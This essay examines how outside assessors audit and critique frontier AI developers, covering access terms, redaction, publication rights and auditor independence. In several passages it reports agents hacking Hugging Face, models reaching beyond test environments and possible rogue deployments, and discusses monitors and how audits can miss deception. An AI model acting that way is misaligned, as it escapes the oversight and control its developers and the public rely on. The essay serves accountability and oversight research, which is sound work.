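# Designing independent audits and public critiques of frontier AI developers

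## Who examines frontier AI developers, and how audits differ from critiques

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and publish some of the results. Two kinds of outsider check that work. An assessor examines a developer, usually with its cooperation, and aims to report neutrally. A critic argues in public that a developer is falling short and presses it to change, usually using only public information. Assessors need a developer's consent for inside access. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no law yet obliges developers to admit outside evaluators, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

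### The main actors

The best-known assessors are small research organisations, mostly nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how far AI systems can act on their own and how well developers monitor them. In September 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. It was one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements in detail. Under Apollo's agreement, six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Transluce, another of the four, will examine OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue what their developers intend.

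Commercial firms sell similar work. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting company Accenture, through its specialist AI business Faculty, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Assessors with this kind of access to internal systems and employees are called embedded assessors. It is not always clear whether a firm belongs in this category. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, also signed with OpenAI in November, but its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. To Mowshowitz, that looks a lot like contract work.

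Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that their pre-release testing has found safety problems that developers then fixed. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give CAISI early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. These institutes also need developers' permission. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

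Scorecards grade several developers on the same criteria. Examples are the website AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and SaferAI's ratings of how mature each company's risk management is.

Campaign groups produce papers, open letters and demands. Staff at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, warned in a September 2026 paper of capture, in which assessors come to serve the companies they check. They added that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

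### Evaluations, audits, reviews, scorecards and critiques

An evaluation, in the everyday sense, is a test in which researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, either to learn what it can do or to catch it behaving badly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make the results informative outside the specific settings of the test, though he also thinks they can be very meaningful.

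Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it. Verification, by contrast, means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a training run used. In an audit, outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Even a clever test of a public chatbot is therefore not an audit, because the tester has no access to non-public information.

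Developers also write their own reports on how risky they think their models are, and an outside reviewer can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR did this in October and November 2026 for two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research and development. Starting from the developer's text saves the reviewer a great deal of time, but the reviewer may also miss what the developer left out.

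Scorecard makers prioritize breadth over depth. They ask the same questions about every company and grade each one on the answers, which they draw mostly from published material.

A critique is an argument that a developer has fallen short, meant to change what the developer does. In August 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) sent Anthropic questions about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. On 2 September he wrote again to call the answers "insufficient". The company had not released the logs he asked for or addressed his question about how many times in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, the sealed-off environment meant to confine it. Casar could show that Anthropic had not given the number, but he could not find it out himself. An auditor with access to the incident records might have been able to count the cases, but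 would then have had to keep much of what the records held confidential.

### Generating facts and analysing evidence

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research drew a distinction that these labels obscure, between assessments that generate facts and assessments that analyse evidence. Testing a model on a series of hacking tasks or trying to break into a developer's network generates facts, such as which tasks the model solved or how far the intruder got. Analysing evidence means taking many such facts and working out how much danger they add up to. Shlegeris counts METR's and UK AISI's dangerous-capability tests and Apollo's tests for scheming as fact generation. He counts the scorecards and METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as evidence analysis. METR's Frontier Risk Report involves both.

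Generating facts about current models is largely an engineering job. Many models now work as agents, which take long sequences of actions using software tools. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues explain in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that an evaluator has to scrutinise the whole sequence, because an agent may have reached the right result by a shortcut. Several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to run on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, not counting the cost of the engineers who build and maintain the test equipment. The records of agents' actions are so long that evaluators use other AI tools to search them, and then have to evaluate those tools.

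An analyst of evidence may never work with a model directly. The analyst traces which facts a conclusion rests on, identifies which are missing, and asks whether the conclusion would still hold if one of them were wrong. Shlegeris expects that when the risks are most serious, outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts and the developer will report the rest. The analyst would then be several steps removed from any single test. Shlegeris sees little gain in having the people who attack a developer's network work for the organisation that writes the overall assessment, and he finds it odd that writers on auditing, including Brundage and colleagues, so often treat the two jobs as one.

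He is probably right about employers but less clearly right about skills. An analyst who gets most of the facts from the developer and cannot rerun a test has little protection against a company that reports only flattering results. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors above the most basic level to reproduce a sample of the developer's internal evaluations. The analyst can hire a subcontractor to rerun tests, but has to know enough to ask for the right one.

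Shlegeris also asks whether a report's conclusion depends on facts that its readers never see. He calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult and plans to find a gentler name. Auditors withhold such facts to protect commercial secrets. The scorecards he lists don't rely on private facts, and neither does a critic who works from public documents. A sceptical reader can check such a critique line by line, but has to take much of an audit on trust.

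### How much an audit can establish

How far readers should trust an audit's conclusion depends on what the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence the conclusion deserves. A high level does not imply a favourable conclusion, since an auditor could find with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

In the table, black-box access means sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. White-box access is full access, including to the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

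| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
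| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; safety cases, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring systems; collusion; tampered hardware |
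| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, where auditors begin to test whether the developer is actively deceiving them. Up to AAL-2, they assume it is not, so they can catch mistakes and sloppiness but will probably miss determined deception. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even a reader who expects the developer to cheat, such as a rival government relying on a treaty.

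At higher levels, auditors also examine more of the company, because an accurate finding about one component can lead them to a wrong conclusion about the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, auditors who approve the flagship chatbot may never see a riskier version that staff use internally. A system that passed in March may also have new tools and looser filters by April.

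The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of practice at the end of 2025 and names METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach it. Most evaluators at that time had only the access of an ordinary user. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It treats AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, and offers a guess that they might become so in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon. Its cost estimates are equally rough, at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

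All of this is a proposal, and some of its authors have a stake in it. They include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, and the lead author co-founded a think tank to promote frontier AI auditing (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). Since then, OpenAI has agreed in November 2026 to share training checkpoints and internal data, which is more access than AAL-1 provides, but the scope is narrower. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is a central question for an AAL-2 auditor.

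### The turn of 2026, and what it left open

A run of incidents in the summer of 2026 made outside assessment a political issue. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the software repository Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta reported that some of their models had reached beyond their test environments. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged permanent, employee-level access for independent evaluators, who could publish without the company's editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised "independent evaluators with employee-like access" (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.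 It commits the companies to four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no penalties, and the signatories did not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards the auditors will apply (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*).

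Even with better access, an assessor still has to decide how to weigh serious failures against minor ones. Anyone who spends months inside a developer will find many problems, from a document filed late to a model that breaks into a stranger's computers. A plain list makes these two look equally serious, and an average can hide the more serious one.

Assessing developers fairly is difficult because some disclose far more than others. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it, and that some people at Google DeepMind then thought the site less credible. A more generous guess about Google's security would have rewarded the company for disclosing little. "Even-handed" can mean applying the same questions and thresholds to every developer, or giving each developer similar amounts of praise and blame. An assessor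 anxious to look neutral may slide from the first to the second without noticing.

Auditors must also be willing to publish damaging findings. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, NPR reports. Critics usually have no such relationship to protect, but they rarely see the same evidence.

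## Agreeing scope, access and publication terms before an assessment begins

Few outside rules limit the terms a developer can set for an assessor's access, so for now each assessor has to negotiate its own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

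### Four arrangements from 2026

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote a joint public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. A company could withdraw without any announcement until it had approved its facts for publication, an option METR calls silent exit.

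From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, though CNA reports that the two organisations have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

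On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun work with access much like that of its own staff. Reuters reported that this is the highest of three access tiers Anthropic is developing. Under the lowest tier, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

The fourth arrangement is the set of agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes their terms at length.

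| Term | METR pilot, February–March | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic's tiers, from October | OpenAI's agreements, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment? | How well does OpenAI monitor its agents? | Narrow in tier 1; risks, incidents and company practices in tier 3 | A separate question for each assessor |
| Access | Most capable internal models; non-public facts about their use and monitoring | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | More at each tier; tier 3 roughly matches Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the project |
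| Time | A one-month window | Three weeks | Permanent, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Redaction | Companies could remove any non-public fact about themselves; METR noted this only if highly relevant to its conclusions | OpenAI could remove sensitive information; the assessors could not disclose this on their own authority | In tiers 2 and 3, assessors may publicly challenge removals | Apollo may explain how removals affect its conclusions |
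| Publication | No company approval of the public report; silent exit before then | Broad summary only | Tier 1 needs approval; tiers 2 and 3 do not | Two reports from Apollo; nothing public from Transluce about internal-only models |

### The question

A developer can keep a serious failure out of a report without withholding any documents, by agreeing to a question that does not cover it. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), addressed a narrow question. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher on contract spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Its scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR listed these exclusions at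 the top of the report, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a verdict on how OpenAI handled the incident.

METR had wanted a broader inquiry, and in late July it set out what a thorough investigation of such an incident would cover, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards running, and how the agents' reasoning changed along the way. They would ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for causes, such as training runs that had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address them. The August inquiry was mainly about what the agents had done, but judging whether it could happen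 again also requires knowing the causes.

The form of the question matters too. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo sets out four claims for Apollo to test: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each is specific enough to turn out false. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most of what companies say about loss of control is too vague for that. Cotra worked on the Hugging Face inquiry for METR but was giving her own views. She would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses and look for evidence than check a company's list, because no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

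For its autumn *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR started from Anthropic's published text but could compare it with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought that the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reviewer who saw only the published text would have had little basis for that last finding.

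### One model or the whole company

Assessors have mostly examined one model at a time, shortly before its release. METR released a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, according to its list of publications. About two weeks later, in the Hugging Face hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype began breaking out of a test environment. A review that begins only when a company is about to release a model would not have covered the prototype.

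METR's pilot assessed the company as a whole, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of product launches. In its June 2026 progress report, METR calls this a much more promising way to assess misalignment. However, an assessor who covers a whole company in a month will examine most of it in little depth.

OpenAI's November agreement with METR is much narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. It can sample checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and records of what the model did. But a serious failure in a smaller run, or in a model already in use inside the company, would be out of scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey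 of misalignment. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

As a reasonable compromise, the developer could list every model and major training run, and the assessor could choose which to examine closely. The assessor could then at least report how much of the company it had not examined.

### Systems, records and staff

METR's team at Anthropic has company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. These exclusions are easy to defend, but each could hide something serious. Without customer data, METR may be unable to see for itself what a model did to a customer. A company that puts its lawyers in charge of an incident inquiry may be able to claim privilege over much of the record. A model's architecture may affect whether humans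 can still read its reasoning, and reading it is one of the main ways to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. An assessor that accepts such exclusions should at least ask for a list of the incidents whose files it cannot see.

An assessor also needs to know whether the records it receives are complete. At OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigators got a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters. They could not run the main model involved in the hack, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. In its July proposals, METR had asked to run every model involved and see whether the behaviour recurred in similar situations. It also asked for complete transcripts, staff interviews, and permission to search the training data automatically for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested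 ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

Interviews can reveal failures that nobody wrote down. An engineer may know that a monitor was switched off for a week, or that a manager overruled a warning in a meeting. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Reuters' sources said that one of the measures then under discussion between companies and assessors was to have company employees observe the outsiders as they worked, which would make privacy harder. In the July–August review at OpenAI, both researchers had an escort on site.

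Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This condition has some justification, because an informal remark may be wrong and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it confirms. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. But asking for an attestation also reveals to the company that an employee disclosed the information, and if only a few people knew it, managers may be able to guess who.

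### The dismissals at OpenAI

That risk became clearer around the start of October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Wang warned colleagues who raise concerns or work closely with such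 groups that they "could be next".

OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company told The Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not published the details, which an employer may have legal reasons to withhold, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

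The effect on other staff is much the same whichever is right. Anyone at OpenAI who is now asked for an assessment interview knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over the handling of information, and that one of them says he never learned what he had done wrong. The safest course is to say little, so an assessor who hears of no problems can't tell whether there were none or people were afraid to mention them.

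In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". They also asked it to keep its commitment to embed outside assessors and to preserve people's ability to monitor models' reasoning. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. Written rules would be useful whichever account of the dismissals is true. The rules should specify what staff may tell an assessor without asking permission, and should protect staff who follow them. An assessor can make such rules a condition of starting work.

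### Time

OpenAI first planned two days on site for the Hugging Face inquiry. The inquiry grew to six days over three visits because the first data were incomplete and OpenAI invited the investigators back. METR estimates that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts for the public sooner. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

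A short deadline is most harmful when the question is whether something rare has ever happened. One of the claims Apollo will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose that one transcript in 10,000 contains an attempt, and that an assessor has time to examine 5,000 chosen at random. The chance of finding none is about 61 per cent, even if the assessor recognises every attempt they read. The assessor could then truthfully report finding no attempts, and many readers would conclude that there had been none.

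A fixed end date also gives a developer a reason to hand over records slowly. If the important files arrive in the last week, the assessor must either publish without studying them or ask for more time as a favour. It would be fairer to start the assessment period when the agreed records arrive, and to extend it automatically if they prove incomplete.

### Redaction and the case for confidentiality

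Redaction is the removal of information from a report at the developer's request, and developers have good reasons to want some of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI worry that assessors could take secrets to rivals. Thieves also target assessors. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and had tried and failed to reach internal data in May. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information and has since spent more on security, but a developer could reasonably consider both incidents when deciding what to hand over.

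METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what is driving the speedup could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks that worry METR worse.

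This is a plausible reason to withhold a training method, but a less convincing one to withhold, say, a count of incidents, which would not help a rival build anything. Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument both favour withholding information, so an outsider cannot tell which of them decided a given case. Cotra wants competitors to learn from these reports. She argues that companies rarely share details with one another in private, so publication is the main way for them to find out which safety practices work elsewhere. Publishing the evidence also brings in scientists who gain less from moving fast, and lets readers judge whether the assessor did a good job. Cotra and McCandlish could both get much of what they want if companies withheld the details that speed up research and published those about how they manage risk. Some evidence, such as a measurement of how fast models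 are improving, would be hard to sort because it is relevant to both research and risk management.

Assessors and companies have arrived at three partial remedies. One is to limit in advance what a company may remove. Anthropic says it can require only "narrowly defined" redactions from METR. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. That restriction is valuable, although "confidential" could cover nearly everything inside a company. A short written list of permitted grounds for removal would leave less room for dispute.

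Another remedy is to give assessors the right to say that something has been left out. METR had this right in its November assessment of Anthropic, where it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they know to trust the conclusions less. In the pilot, METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. Readers learned even less about redactions in the July–August review at OpenAI, because the reviewers could not disclose them on their own authority. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI cut the summary heavily or left it alone. METR and Redwood said they expect more transparency in future.

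The third remedy is a right to contest redactions. METR and other assessors in Anthropic's upper two tiers may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR had already tried something similar in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. It read the unredacted report and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. A public objection can embarrass a company into giving way, but nobody outside the company can decide the dispute.

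### The right to publish

Amodei pledged to give up editorial control, and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". As late as 5 October, however, both companies were privately asking for strict control over what assessors could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to be softening its position in talks with some assessors.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that assessors it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new assessors. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice let assessors disclose whether it had made major redactions. The July–August review had not followed that practice. Reuters also saw an existing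 contract of the kind companies use with firms that evaluate their models. Such contracts can bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Assessors have set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

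Anthropic's tiers separate new partners from old ones. Anthropic must approve a new partner's first reports before they are published, and then decides whether to offer the partner more access and freer publication. It has said that it will consider this for SecureBio after the current review. A trial period is understandable, but a first-tier assessor that finds a grave failure needs approval to publish it from the company that will also decide whether the assessor moves up a tier.

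A company can influence a report without having a veto. METR sent participants in its pilot a draft of the public report a week before publication, for notice rather than approval, and made minor edits after hearing from them. After the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgment calls. METR also acknowledged that it had left some unflattering claims out of the pilot report and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A developer's comments can correct errors, and if the assessor published a log of the changes it made in response, readers could see whether the comments did more than that.

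Silent exit can do the most damage because it can remove a whole company from the public report. Suppose that five developers join a pilot and one leaves after reading its private report because the result is too embarrassing. The public report would cover the other four, and every sentence in it could be accurate, but the worst result would be missing. There is no evidence that this happened in METR's pilot. METR offered this option to get companies to join an unprecedented exercise, and it acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

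### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

Altman promised "employee-like access" before any of these details were settled, and the two sides now disagree about whether OpenAI has kept that promise. In its account of the November agreements, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors get "deep access", including some of the internal resources its own researchers use. It describes the agreements as a first phase and as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. It says it worked out the procedures with the assessors' input to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the field has not yet standardised its norms.

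According to Mowshowitz, all three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalls that during his last week at OpenAI, he heard outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

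Mowshowitz agrees with them about the pledge, though he is glad the projects exist. The assessors cannot see the company's Slack messages and can speak only to some employees. The projects are also short and do not cover OpenAI's own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, calls METR's part "extremely narrow" but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step.

The critics are right if "employee-like" has its ordinary meaning. Employees can read their colleagues' messages, and most stay longer than six weeks. OpenAI may well be meeting the Accord, but the Accord requires very little, and compliance doesn't settle whether the company has kept a more demanding promise. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to what both chief executives described, which suggests that the promise was feasible. OpenAI could still catch up, as it and Transluce intend to begin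 a second project in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect decisions to release them.

### Minimum terms for an independent report

Many of the weaker terms described above are tolerable in a pilot, and a report written under them can still be useful. Calling it independent is another matter, whoever pays for it. METR's pilot falls short because of silent exit, the July–August summary because its authors could not freely disclose redactions, and any report from Anthropic's first tier because the company must approve it. A report should meet all of these conditions:

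- The report states the question, who chose it, and which models, periods and incidents the developer ruled out.
- The assessor can follow evidence beyond the agreed scope, or can tell readers that the developer refused.
- The assessor chooses its own samples from complete records, and can publish a list of the access it asked for and did not get.
- Staff can speak to the assessor in private, under written rules that protect them from retaliation.
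- If records arrive late or incomplete, the deadline moves.
- The contract lists the permitted grounds for redaction, and embarrassment is not among them.
- The assessor can always say that the developer removed something, say whether its conclusions depended on it, and dispute the removal in public.
- The developer can correct errors of fact within a fixed number of days, but cannot veto, rewrite or delay the conclusions.
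- If the developer withdraws, the assessor can name it and say at what stage it left.

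## Deciding who chooses and pays the assessor

Good terms protect an assessment once it begins, but a developer can influence the result beforehand by choosing the assessor. In most industries that use outside auditors, the audited company picks the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. Economists have measured how this arrangement affects auditors' findings, and the effects are large enough that AI developers and lawmakers should hesitate to copy it.

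### How dependence softens honest findings

Assessors make many small decisions that no contract can settle in advance. They must judge whether a transcript shows a model deceiving its user or merely getting confused, and whether to put a weakness in the summary or on page 40. An honest assessor could go either way on each of these, but one who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to give the developer the benefit of the doubt every time, and may do so without noticing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

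*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several ways this dependence can arise. A small assessor may come to rely on regular contracts from one company. Staff who used to work for a developer may own shares in it that they cannot yet sell, and others may hope to work there later. An assessor that takes no money can still worry that developers will stop inviting outsiders in, as METR worried after the Hugging Face hack.

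Letting a developer choose its assessor can bias the published results even if no assessor is biased. Suppose that five honest assessors would each estimate a risk from the same evidence, and that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on the truth. If the developer can tell from their past work who will give the lowest estimate, and hires only that one, readers will never see the other four estimates, and the published one will on average be too low by about 1.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation here is roughly the typical size of one assessor's error.

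### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules already required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify anyone who filed false reports.

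Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

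- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

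Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59 per cent over it. Auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the readings falsely showed compliance.

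Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the change. Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

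The new system did not end false reporting. For particles, 39 per cent of auditors' readings still fell in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of back-check readings. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, though non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who wanted to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency if back-checks were the only change, and random assignment by itself would not stop an auditor on too low a fee from skipping the measurements.

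### Bond ratings and factory audits

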